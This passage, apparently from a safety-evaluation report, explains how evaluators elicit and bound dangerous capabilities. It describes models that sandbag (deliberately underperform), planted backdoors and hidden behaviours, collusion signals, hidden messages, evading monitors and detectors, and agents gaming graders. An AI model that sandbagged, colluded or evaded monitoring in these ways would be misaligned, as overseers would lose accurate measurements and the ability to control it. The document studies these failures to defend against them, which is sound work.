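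A hundred parameters can't hold much new knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters hold 200 bits, about as much as 25 characters of plain text. The estimate is only a rough guide here because it concerns facts stored across whole models, but 200 bits is too little to teach a model arithmetic or biology. The training must mostly have changed which of its existing abilities the model uses, or just how it lays out its answers.

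The weakness for an upper bound is that the study assumes, without testing, that full fine-tuning reaches the ceiling. Suppose a model scores 20 before training and 60 after full fine-tuning, and a small run reaches 58. The small run has recovered 38 of 40 points, or 95% of the gap. If better data could have taken the same model to 80, the small run has recovered only 38 of 60 points, or 63%. Recovering 95% of the gap to F therefore doesn't show how far F is from A, the best score the stated actor could reach.

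A follow-up, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), uses the same idea to look for hidden habits in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of running any. An earlier search through many prompts had found this habit, but no prompt that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of each behavior while letting only 5% of the LoRA parameters change. It reached 64% of its fully trained score for inventing code runs and 0% for the other two. When every LoRA parameter could change, the model learned all three behaviors and the difference disappeared.

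Kane and colleagues got similar results with models in which they had planted a hidden habit. They couldn't distinguish five such models from clean ones using ten kinds of prompt attack, but they could by training 5% of the parameters on 450 examples. The results were less clear for laziness, which all the models learned slowly, including the one with the hidden habit. They haven't established how often the method gives false positives or false negatives. They also tested behaviors that every model could produce, and distinguishing a hidden ability from a missing one may be harder. Still, the results are a warning about ordinary fine-tuning, since a model trained without limits can score highly whether or not it already had the ability.

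### Counting the information in bits

The number of training examples is a crude measure of how much a model has learned, because examples differ in how much information they carry. The answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits for a model that is guessing evenly, while a whole program can carry hundreds. This fits the difference Greenblatt and colleagues found between programming and multiple-choice questions.

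Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure in bits. It starts from the model's loss on an example, which is

ℓ = −log₂ p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A probability of 1/2 means a loss of one bit, and 1/256 means eight bits. The loss is also the length of the shortest message that could convey the answer to somebody who has the same model.

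Imagine that Alice has a set of questions with answers, and Bob has only the questions. They hold identical copies of a model and have agreed on how to train it. Alice sends the first answer, which costs ℓ₁ bits. Both train their copies on it and still have identical models. She sends the second answer, which now costs ℓ₂ bits under the updated model, and so on through all n examples. The whole message costs

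ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ.

At the end Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights. Let T be that model's average loss on new questions of the same kind. Sending n new answers would still cost about nT bits, which is the part that training did not make predictable. Subtracting it leaves the excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nT.

This is the amount of information from the training data that went into the weights and helps with new questions. Training may pass over the data many times, but the sum counts each example only once, just before the model first trains on it.

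Two invented cases show what the number means. In one, an evaluator trains on four examples with losses of 8, 3, 2 and 1 bits, and the finished model has a test loss of 1 bit. Then

EDL = (8 + 3 + 2 + 1) − 4 × 1 = 10 bits.

Seven of the ten bits come from the first example, which suggests that the model already had the ability and needed to see what kind of answer to give. In the other case, the evaluator trains on 1,000 examples with an average loss of 5 bits, and the final test loss is 2 bits:

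EDL = 1,000 × 5 − 1,000 × 2 = 3,000 bits.

The 1,000-example model absorbed 300 times as much information, which suggests that fine-tuning taught it the task. The averages per example don't show this difference, because they are 2.5 and 3 bits. The evaluator needs to look at both the total and how the average changes as the dataset grows.

### What eliciting and teaching look like

After the four examples, more examples would add almost nothing to the total, because the model's predictions have stopped improving. The average therefore falls from 2.5 bits per example with four examples to 1.25 with eight and about 0.6 with sixteen. Donoway and colleagues expect this steady fall whenever training elicits an ability.

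When training teaches the model something, the average number of bits it absorbs per example can rise at first. Suppose the evaluator in the 1,000-example case had stopped after 100. The losses up to that point average 7 bits and the test loss is 6.5, so the model has absorbed only half a bit per example. By 1,000 examples, it has absorbed an average of 3 bits per example, because the early examples have begun to help it predict later ones.

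*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) tests these patterns in several model families, on tasks from arithmetic and reading comprehension to multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to bring out a large part of its best performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacked to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

The best evidence that the patterns depend on prior knowledge comes from an experiment by Donoway and colleagues. After they taught models multiplication, a task that had looked like teaching looked like elicitation instead, and the information it required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When they shuffled the answers at random, EDL fell close to zero, as expected, because there was nothing left to learn.

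The experiments also help evaluators who train with LoRA choose an adapter size. An adapter with too few parameters for the information in the data will do worse than full fine-tuning, so a low score may reflect the adapter's size rather than the model's ability. LoRA began to fall behind at about one bit or more per trained parameter when the task had to be taught, and at 0.01 to 0.1 bits when training only had to elicit the ability. An adapter with 2,000 parameters would therefore be too small for the 3,000-bit case, while 100 to 1,000 parameters should be enough for the 10-bit one. Nobody yet has a theory that explains these thresholds.

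### When the count misleads

A small EDL can mean that the model needed little training or that the training failed. If 1,000 examples have an average loss of 5 bits and the finished model's test loss is also 5 bits, EDL is zero. This can happen because the model is unable to learn the task or because the evaluator chose a poor learning rate (the size of each change to the weights). A small EDL suggests a latent ability only if performance also rose sharply.

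EDL also depends on the training method, so models should be compared only when they are trained the same way. Short runs give noisy values. A model that learns to begin every reply with "The answer is" will also show a quick burst of absorbed information unrelated to the task, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the reply that contains the answer.

Rare skills are a bigger problem for safety. If a new technique lowers the loss by 5 bits on just 1% of the test questions, the average loss falls by 0.05 bits per question. That would hardly show in EDL, even if the 1% were the only dangerous questions in the test.

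EDL's main limitation is that it describes a training run that has already happened. Donoway and colleagues leave open whether how EDL grows with more data could predict the highest score a model can reach, which is what an evaluator most wants to know. Their analysis also covers only supervised fine-tuning, not how much a model learns from each attempt in reinforcement learning.

### Reading a learning curve

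The simplest check is to train the same model on different amounts of data and plot the score, with each step along the horizontal axis doubling the number of examples. In the invented example here, the test runs from 0 to 100 and the danger threshold is 60. The scores in brackets assume that the trend continues.

| Demonstrations | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
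| Score | 20 | 28 | 36 | 44 | (52) | (60) | (68) |

The score rises by 8 points with each doubling, so the trend is

score = 20 + 8 × log₂(n / 32).

At 2,048 demonstrations the trend gives 68. It can't continue forever, since it would pass 100 soon after 32,000 demonstrations, and it might flatten much earlier. But the evaluator has no reason to think that it flattens at 256, where they stopped only because the money ran out. A score of 44 is therefore not an upper bound. Adding a margin of 10 would not be enough, because an actor with four times as many demonstrations might reach the threshold. The margin has to cover the gap between the evaluator's dataset and the largest one that the stated actor could afford, which may be very large for outsiders with public weights.

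If the scores had been 36, 43, 44 and 44, the case for a limit near 44 would be stronger. That limit would still apply only to this kind of data and training, because weak demonstrations or too small an adapter can also flatten the curve. The evaluator can change the demonstrations and the adapter size one at a time to see whether the plateau moves. Each score should also come from several runs, because chance differences between runs on small datasets can easily exceed 8 points.

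A curve that stays flat near the bottom is the easiest to misread as proof that the model can't learn the task, because some tasks show no progress until the model has seen enough different examples. Donoway and colleagues compare this to collecting a full set of coupons. If a task needs 50 separate pieces of knowledge and each example shows one at random, 50 examples will cover only about 32 of them. Seeing all 50 takes about 225 examples on average. If the model can't do the task until it has every piece, fine-tuning it on 100 examples would show no progress.

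### From smaller models to larger ones

Late jumps of this kind also occur as models grow. An ability is *emergent* if smaller models score no better than chance on a task and larger ones suddenly score well above it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked whether fine-tuning a model that still scored at chance could help predict when later models would succeed with a prompt alone.

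They used copies of the OpenLLaMA models saved at different stages of pretraining, and ranked them by their pretraining loss, where a lower loss means a stronger model. Fine-tuning on a task moved the jump to weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. In slightly simplified notation, they described this with

score = b + s × max(E(D) − loss, 0),
E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

Here b is the score of a model that can't do the task, s is how steeply scores rise after the jump, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. E(D) is the loss at which the jump occurs, and the researchers fit k, α and C to the data.

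The formula also implies that a single model's score can stay flat as training data increases, then begin to rise. Suppose that E(D) = 1.5 + 0.05 × log₂ D, the model's loss is 2.0, and s is 100 points. Up to D = 1,024, E(D) is no higher than 2.0, so the score stays at b. After that, each doubling of D adds 5 points. An evaluator with 500 examples would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that the model could not learn the task.

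Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to 3-billion-parameter models and extrapolated back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. They checked their predictions of the jump with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the predictions met the accuracy standard they had set on all four tests. For general knowledge and school math, they could predict ahead to models trained with about four times as much compute, but for common sense and grammar, only about twice as much. They also predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at around 325 billion parameters, but they had no model of that size to check this with.

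A fourfold increase in compute gives little advance warning, because developers can increase their compute by more than that between generations. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out this limit. It also raises a question that Snell and colleagues had left open, which is whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up one that would have emerged later. The answer matters only when fine-tuning is used to set an upper bound on what prompting can achieve, since that bound is looser if fine-tuning sped the ability up.

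Later work has made forecasting look harder in one respect, because a forecast based on a single series of models may be wrong by chance alone. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes ten training runs at each of several model sizes. The runs at each size differed only in their random starting point, but the same ability appeared at different moments, although larger models acquired it earlier on average. Other researchers predict loss, which changes more smoothly than test scores. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), one method predicts a model's loss on one dataset from its loss on another, for models trained with up to about twenty times as much compute. That is further ahead than Snell and colleagues could forecast, but predicting loss is not the same as predicting when a model will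 be able to do a particular dangerous thing.

### Scores that come out too high

More data raises the score, but some of the gain may come from learning patterns in the test rather than how to do the task. In Snell and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning raised scores even for models that still couldn't do the task. They attribute most of this gain to trivial patterns, such as which answers are most common. On their set of school math problems, always giving the most frequent answer from the training data would score 2.6%.

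Memorized answers can distort a score much more. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also trained their model on 400 codes from the Gene Ontology, a similar catalogue for genes and proteins, and tested it on 400 others. Of the 379 test codes that the model didn't know at the start, it got only 5.8% right at any point during training. On the medical catalogue, where it was tested on the same facts it was trained on, it ended at 71.9%. An evaluator who let test questions slip into the training data could raise a score from about 6% to about 70%.

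If fine-tuning teaches the model a new skill, its score is still an upper bound on what prompting can achieve, but a looser one, which may lead a developer to hold back a safe model. If the model memorizes test answers, its score is misleading even when people can train the model, because anyone who already has the answers gains nothing from a model that repeats them. Evaluators can detect memorization by keeping some types of question out of the training data altogether. They should interpret a low score on those questions with care, because a model may have a skill but fail to apply it to new types of question.

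### Scores that come out too low

Too much training can produce a score that understates what the model can do, which for safety is a worse error than overstating it. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets with four LoRA settings each, and tested them after each of five passes through the data. Scores on the trained task rose during almost all of the training, so most practitioners would have kept the last version.

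Some of those versions could no longer answer anything else. Two of the datasets called for one-letter or one-word answers, and models trained on them often answered open questions about dangerous topics the same way. An automatic judge then rated many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues were measuring how willing the models were to cause harm, but an evaluator of dangerous abilities could make the opposite mistake and underestimate a model. If the proxy task is multiple choice and the real test asks for a written plan, a model that replies "B" will look incapable. Evaluators should read a sample of the replies before trusting the score.

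Stopping training earlier can prevent side effects, but it gives up some task performance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly well beyond that task. The models mastered the task before the side effects appeared. Stopping at that point avoided both the bad behavior and a loss of truthfulness in most cases, and kept more than 90% of the task performance. A developer of a commercial product would accept that loss. An evaluator looking for an upper bound should also keep the later version, because losing a tenth of a score of 50 would take away 5 points, half of a 10-point margin.

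Training can also make a model forget things the evaluator needs it to know. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tracked 43 gene codes that their model knew before training, and it was more likely to forget the ones missing from the training data. A model may also have lost knowledge before the evaluator received it. *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (2024) found that models fine-tuned for chat almost always knew fewer facts than their base models. If outsiders will have access to the base model, evaluators should fine-tune that as well.

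A model whose score has dropped may still have the ability. Jain and colleagues trained small models on children's stories, some with a twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. The models stopped, but a simple classifier could still identify from their internal activations which stories should have one. When the fine-tuning used a low learning rate, almost all of that information remained. Further training might restore the ability with little effort, so an evaluator who has lowered a score by overtraining has learned little about what an attacker could achieve.

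Most of these errors can be fixed by saving the model at several points in training, trying more than one setting, and choosing among the results by their scores on questions set aside for that purpose. Picking the best of many runs biases the score slightly upward, which is the safer direction for an upper bound.

This search covers only the options the evaluator thought of. The forum essay *Thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation* gives the example of chess, where the training data can present a game as one block of standard notation or as moves that the user and the model take turns sending. The essay argues that the format can determine how well the fine-tuned model plays, and that with many independent groups at work, one may stumble on a much better format than the evaluators used. A learning curve can't show this, because every point on it comes from the same format.

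## What if nobody can demonstrate the dangerous task?

A learning curve needs demonstrations, and there may be few or none for the tasks that worry evaluators most. This can happen for four reasons.

| Why demonstrations are missing | Example | What evaluators may still have |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has done the task | Controlling one's own internal activations so that a detector reading them notices nothing | A way to score attempts |
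| Doing it would be harmful or illegal | Breaking into the network of a working hospital | Practice networks and harmless tasks that need similar skills |
| It takes weeks of expert work | Finding an unknown flaw in a widely used program and building a working attack on it | A few demonstrations, or demonstrations of some of the steps |
| The model may be better than any person | Recognizing who runs an anonymous account from the writing alone | Worse demonstrations than the model could give |

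Evaluators can pay experts to demonstrate a task, but expert time is expensive. If one demonstration takes three weeks, 256 of them take almost 15 years of work. Even an unlimited budget can't provide human demonstrations of a task that only an AI system can attempt.

Even when experts can do the task, it is harder to demonstrate to a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering. A full demonstration would include the reasoning, and Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* describes writing a long reasoning trace for such a model as very hard for a person. It suggests that experts could instead make small corrections to the model's own attempts or rate individual steps.

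### The imitation ceiling

Supervised fine-tuning makes a model more likely to give the demonstrator's answers, whether or not they are right. A model that learned perfectly from unlimited demonstrations would perform exactly as well as the demonstrator. This level of performance is the imitation ceiling.

Suppose a demonstrator solves 60% of a set of problems, while the model solves 70% when prompted and could solve 80% at its best. The effect of fine-tuning the model on the demonstrator's solutions depends on the demonstrator's mistakes. If they are scattered, so that the right answer is still the most common one for every kind of problem, the model can learn the right answers and score well above 60%. If the demonstrator always fails on the same kinds of problem, the model can learn those failures too, and its score may fall from 70% toward 60%. The evaluator should then discard the fine-tuned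 score and keep the prompted one, which is still 10 points below the model's best.

Real demonstrators are usually somewhere in between. The password-locked models trained on Llama-7B's answers did better than Llama-7B but worse than they could with the password.

People can give better demonstrations by working slowly. Redwood Research points out that a person can spend a week preparing an action that an AI agent produces in five minutes, so the limits of human demonstrators may not matter for most tasks until models are far better than people. But a model that is worse than people at most things could already be better at a few, such as finding a signal that would persuade another copy of itself to collude.

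### Strategies that no person would demonstrate

Even a demonstrator who is as good as the model can set it a bad example. The RE-Bench agents called the scoring function often and generated huge trees of reasoning. Both habits probably suit a system that can produce many variants quickly and cheaply, but copying people might remove them. Redwood Research offers this as an illustration and doesn't measure how much worse an agent would do without these habits.

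Hiding messages in ordinary text is a harder case because there are many ways to do it. A model may be much better at some than at others, and people may not be able to guess which. If the demonstrations use a method the model is bad at, the fine-tuned score will be low even if the model could pass messages well by another method.

### Proxy tasks and parts of tasks

When the real task is too harmful to practice, evaluators can train and test on a proxy. OpenAI did this with harmless biology problems when it fine-tuned gpt-oss. Redwood Research's example is a study in which researchers wrote programming problems and had a red team prompt untrusted models to slip backdoors, or hidden flaws, past the monitoring. They then used statistics and game theory to conservatively estimate how many backdoors the models might insert in real use.

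A proxy gives an upper bound only if any model that could do the dangerous task would also do well on the proxy. The proxy therefore has to be easier for the model than the dangerous task, and what people find easier is a poor guide to what models find easier. If the proxy is much too easy, every model passes and the test rules nothing out. If the model may be sandbagging, fine-tuning on the proxy may also stop it from underperforming there but not on the dangerous task. Greenblatt and colleagues found this when they trained locked models on a domain that they had never locked.

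Parts of the dangerous task can give a firmer bound. If an attack requires several steps in a row, the chance that all of them succeed cannot be greater than the chance that any one of them does:

Pr(whole task) ≤ the lowest Pr(step).

If an attack requires three steps, and a fine-tuned model completes them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05, it can complete the whole attack at most 5% of the time. Evaluators can find this bound without demonstrating the whole attack. If they can demonstrate only the two easier steps, the bound is 80%, which is too high to be useful. The steps that people can demonstrate are often the easy ones, so this method tends to fail for the attacks where evaluators most need a bound.

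The bound also assumes that the attacker cannot bypass the difficult step and gets only one attempt at it. With 20 independent attempts at a step that succeeds 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Evaluators might also train the model on easy versions of a task and hope that it also improves on hard ones. This worked for password-locked models on math problems, where the lock covered the easy problems as well as the hard ones.

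### Demonstrations from another model

Another model can write thousands of demonstrations overnight, including the long reasoning that people can't supply. It may also refuse less often than the model under test or be safer to run. But a model trained to imitate these demonstrations is still limited by their quality. Anthropic had this problem when it used an earlier Claude to train Claude 3.

Recent results are better than that ceiling would suggest. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on reasoning written by much weaker ones and recovered close to 94% of the improvement that reinforcement learning (RL) gives. If RL would raise a model's score from 40 to 60, this training would raise it to almost 59. A plausible explanation is that the stronger model learns to reason at length and then applies its own, greater skill.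 But the comparison is with one RL method, and a better one might have raised scores further.

A teacher that is stronger overall can also be the wrong choice. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) fine-tuned Llama models on three sets of labels: the true answers, answers from GPT-4o, and answers the Llama model produced itself by a method described below. The table gives the percentage of test questions each fine-tuned model got right.

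| Task | True labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a math solution is correct | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Judging whether an answer is true or a common misconception | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

On the second task, an evaluator who relied on GPT-4o would have missed 10 points, which is the entire safety margin in the earlier examples.

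### Weak teachers and strong students

Research on weak teachers began with a different worry, which was how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. An evaluator whose demonstrators are worse than the model has the same problem. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it at OpenAI by letting a small model stand in for the people. Their experiment had three steps:

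1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Its own accuracy is the weak score, W.
2. They fine-tuned a large model on those labels, mistakes included, and measured its accuracy, S.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, C.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W).

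A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have if the teacher had made no mistakes.

Students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. When predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10%, and almost never more than 20%.

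The students had partly learned their teachers' mistakes. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall before the first pass through the training data was complete. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR on language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct answers, which the evaluator doesn't have here. A theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), similarly concludes that the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective, and that too much training fits the student to the teacher's errors.

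Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even where it disagreed with the teacher. For the largest student and the smallest teacher, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or did harm, when teacher and student were close in ability. In chess, training in stages worked better, with each model teaching a slightly larger one.

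Could an evaluator use these figures to correct a score? Rearranging the formula gives

C = W + (S − W) / PGR.

Suppose the demonstrators score 50 and the model scores 54 after training on their work. If the PGR is 80%, the model's ceiling is 55. If it is 50%, the ceiling is 58, and if it is 10%, the ceiling is 90. All three PGRs appeared in the same study, and the evaluator can't measure the PGR for this task without the correct answers. Unless a very similar task with known answers is available, a score from weak demonstrations provides little basis for an upper bound.

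Burns and colleagues give two reasons why people might be worse at teaching a stronger model than the small models were. First, future models will probably be good at imitating people, so they may copy human errors more easily than these students copied a small model's errors. Second, the students had seen a lot of human-level work in pretraining, which may have made their abilities unusually easy to bring out. Pretraining would not include such examples for an ability beyond any human's.

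### Training on the model's own labels

If the teacher's errors are the problem, evaluators could do without a teacher. Wen and colleagues had a pretrained model label a set of examples and then fine-tuned it on its own labels. Their method looks for the labels that fit together best. It scores a complete set of labels as

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

where α is a weight that the researchers choose. Mutual predictability is high when the model can confidently infer each label from all the others. A contradiction would be, for instance, marking two different answers to one math problem as correct. Without that second term, the method might give every example the same label, which is perfectly predictable and useless.

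The search starts from about eight random labels and adds or revises one label at a time. It fixes any contradictions, keeps changes that raise U, and sometimes keeps a change that lowers U to avoid getting stuck early.

On the three tasks in the table, the result came within about one point of training on the true labels. The blog task matters most here because people are bad at it. Five annotators averaged 60%, while the model reached about 80% without being given any correct answers. Much of that ability did not show when the model was prompted with the annotators' labels. This is direct evidence that the imitation ceiling exists and that there is a way to get past it.

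Label accuracy alone doesn't account for the result. Wen and colleagues made other sets of labels with the same accuracy but random errors, and these worked less well. The researchers suspect that the model's own labels fit its understanding of the task better. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes that the method works because coherence keeps the model close to what it learned in pretraining, which prevents overfitting.

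The method's dependence on the model's understanding also limits it. One test defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no reason to think of that rule, and it did no better than chance. So the method can elicit only what the model already treats as the natural meaning of the question, and can't teach the model a new one.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual test datasets make such methods look better than they are. The researchers built harder datasets and tested methods that use no labels and methods that train on an easy task with known answers. No method was reliable on all the harder datasets.

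- **Distracting features.** When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two math solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points. They tended to pick up whatever feature stood out most to the model, whichever one the prompt asked about.
- **Lopsided data.** The task was to rank malicious computer commands as more suspicious than safe ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that trained on them exceeded 0.75. A classifier that had learned only to compare the sizes of numbers reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.67 with an 8-billion one.
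- **Questions without an answer.** The methods were about as confident on political opinions as on math.

Dangerous tasks are likely to have all three problems. For instance, working attacks are rare among harmless examples, and a model may be better at detecting that a plan sounds alarming than at judging whether it would succeed. Canavan and colleagues tested prompts and simple classifiers on the model's activations but did no fine-tuning, so their results don't show how badly a fine-tuned model would do. They also didn't study models that deliberately interfere. Their most important point for evaluators is that the failure can't be detected without true answers, because the evaluator gets a low score and has nothing to compare it with.

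Reinforcement learning can also work without labels, though with some loss of accuracy. *DE-Venus* (2026) reports 42.7% accuracy for the best label-free method, 46.7% with every label, and 47.9% for a method that used only a tenth of them. If that holds for dangerous tasks, training with a few expert judgments may elicit far more of a model's capability than training with none.

A recent result suggests that the effort evaluators put in can make a large difference. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had two people spend seven days tuning four published methods on a task of judging chat replies. A model with half a billion parameters taught one with 4 billion, and the best PGR was 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

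An evaluator who stopped after the first week would have reported a score far below what the same student model could do with the same data. That is a strong argument for a wide safety margin, but it doesn't give evaluators a reliable method, because the agents could submit answers as often as they liked and see the true PGR each time. Their best method also worked on math and code, but another worked on math and failed on code. A third method, tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, gained half a point, within the noise. The agents also looked for shortcuts, such as assuming that the most frequent answer to a math problem was correct.

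All these methods work best for teaching a model to judge, but most dangerous tasks require it to act. Wen and colleagues used a model's judgments to train a chat assistant, by training a grader on the model's own labels and then using that grader for reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant performed as well as one whose grader was trained on human labels, but it was worse at math and coding.

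### How similar should training and test tasks be?

Even if evaluators find a few demonstrations, they still have to decide which tasks to train on and which to keep for the test. Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks split at random, five for training and five for testing. The chance that training misses every task on which the model sandbags depends on how many such tasks there are.

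| Number of tasks on which the model sandbags | Chance that all of them fall in the test set |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 8% |

A model that sandbags only on collusion has a 50% chance of escaping correction. Repeating the experiment with different splits doesn't help, because whenever collusion is in the test set, it is missing from the training set. The evaluators would need several collusion tasks to train on some and test on others.

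But then training may teach the model to collude. Redwood Research's example is a model that evades safety tests by misbehaving only when the year 2024 appears in its prompt. Training could probably teach this even to GPT-2, a model from 2019. Evaluators therefore can't tell from a high score after such training whether the model would have found this strategy on its own.

Training on similar tasks therefore pushes the score too high, and training on dissimilar tasks may leave it too low. Which error matters more depends on the claim. If outsiders can train the model, they can also teach it the skill, so evaluators should train on tasks as close to the test as possible. If the developer keeps the weights and wants to know what the model might do by itself, the same training may produce a false alarm. The developer could then run the evaluation twice, once with similar training tasks and once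 with dissimilar ones. A large difference between the two scores means either that the similar tasks taught the skill or that the model was still underperforming on the tasks left out of training. Training only a few parameters, as Kane and colleagues did, might help distinguish these explanations.

Even when the training and test tasks are the same, a sandbagging model might distinguish human demonstrations from its own writing and underperform only in the test. Redwood Research suggests preventing this by splicing human passages into the model's own answers at irregular points, so that it can't predict who wrote the next word. Evaluators could also watch for a growing gap between how well the model predicts good answers and how well it writes them.

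### Are examples of trying hard enough?

If the model already has the ability, the demonstrations only have to get the model to use it, not teach it the task. If sandbagging is as easy to remove as refusals, a few examples from people doing their best might be enough, even if those people are much worse at the task than the model can be.

If that were right, a small number of mediocre demonstrations should lift a sandbagging model above the demonstrators' level, because it would stop holding back before it learned their weaknesses. Redwood Research tested this by training the password-locked models on a few answers that were better than their locked performance but worse than their performance with the password. Any overshoot beyond the level they reached with many such answers was small and inconsistent. These models probably didn't understand that they were sandbagging, so a model that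 underperforms on purpose might react differently. Still, the evidence for the reply comes almost entirely from good demonstrations.

The reply also doesn't cover abilities that the model still has to learn, which take far more than a few examples to teach, or models that sandbag only on tasks nobody can demonstrate. In those cases, evaluators need a way to reward answers that are better than the demonstrator's.

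## Can reinforcement learning replace demonstrations?

Reinforcement learning (RL) can take a model past the level of any demonstrator, because the model doesn't learn by copying example answers. But the model has to succeed at the task occasionally without help, and the evaluators need a grader that can recognize success, and either condition may fail for dangerous tasks.

### Learning from graded attempts

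*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method that is now widely used, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, which differ because it chooses its words with some randomness.
2. A grader gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm compares the rewards within the group to give each attempt an advantage.
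4. Training changes the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one become less likely.

The formula for the third step is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

The table shows the result for groups of 16 attempts.

| Successes in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
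|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A lone success gets almost four times the push it would get if half the group had succeeded, so GRPO is good at amplifying rare successes. But when every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. (Programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problems just beyond a model's ability are the most likely to produce such groups. The version of GRPO in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards these groups, along with groups in which every attempt succeeds.

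Some forms of RL can learn even when every attempt fails. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give each failure a reward of −1 and don't subtract the group mean. When all attempts fail, training makes those answers less likely, which leaves more probability for answers the model hasn't tried. That may help with a math problem that has a few common wrong answers. It probably helps much less with a task that has many more ways to fail.

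### The price of a rare success

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate | Groups of 16 with at least one success | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.016%, or 1 group in 6,250 | 100,000 |

Larger groups don't reduce the number of attempts needed to get a success. *DeepSeekMath* uses 64 attempts per question. At the lowest success rate in the table, about 1 in 1,560 groups of that size would contain a success, and each group would take four times as much compute.

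A hundred thousand attempts may be affordable when each is a short math problem, but not when each is a hacking exercise that takes the model eight hours and costs $20 in computing. If 100 copies run at once and the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the first success takes about 80 hours and $20,000 on average. At one in 100,000, it takes 11 months and $2 million, and RL needs many successes. Evaluators with a few weeks before a release would see a flat score, the same as if the model couldn't do the task at all.

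If a model fails all N attempts at a task, evaluators can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3/N, so 3,000 failures put it below about 1 in 1,000. But this bound applies only to the model before training. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations might raise the rate far above it.

Long tasks are hard to explore because the success rates of the steps multiply. If each step succeeds 1 time in 10, a three-step task succeeds 1 time in 1,000, and a five-step task 1 time in 100,000. If a grader rewarded each step separately, the first step alone would give the model something to learn from in 81% of groups. In *DeepSeekMath*, scoring each step of a solution also worked better than scoring only the result. But evaluators can reward only the steps they have thought of, so this training favors their own route to the goal over any they missed.

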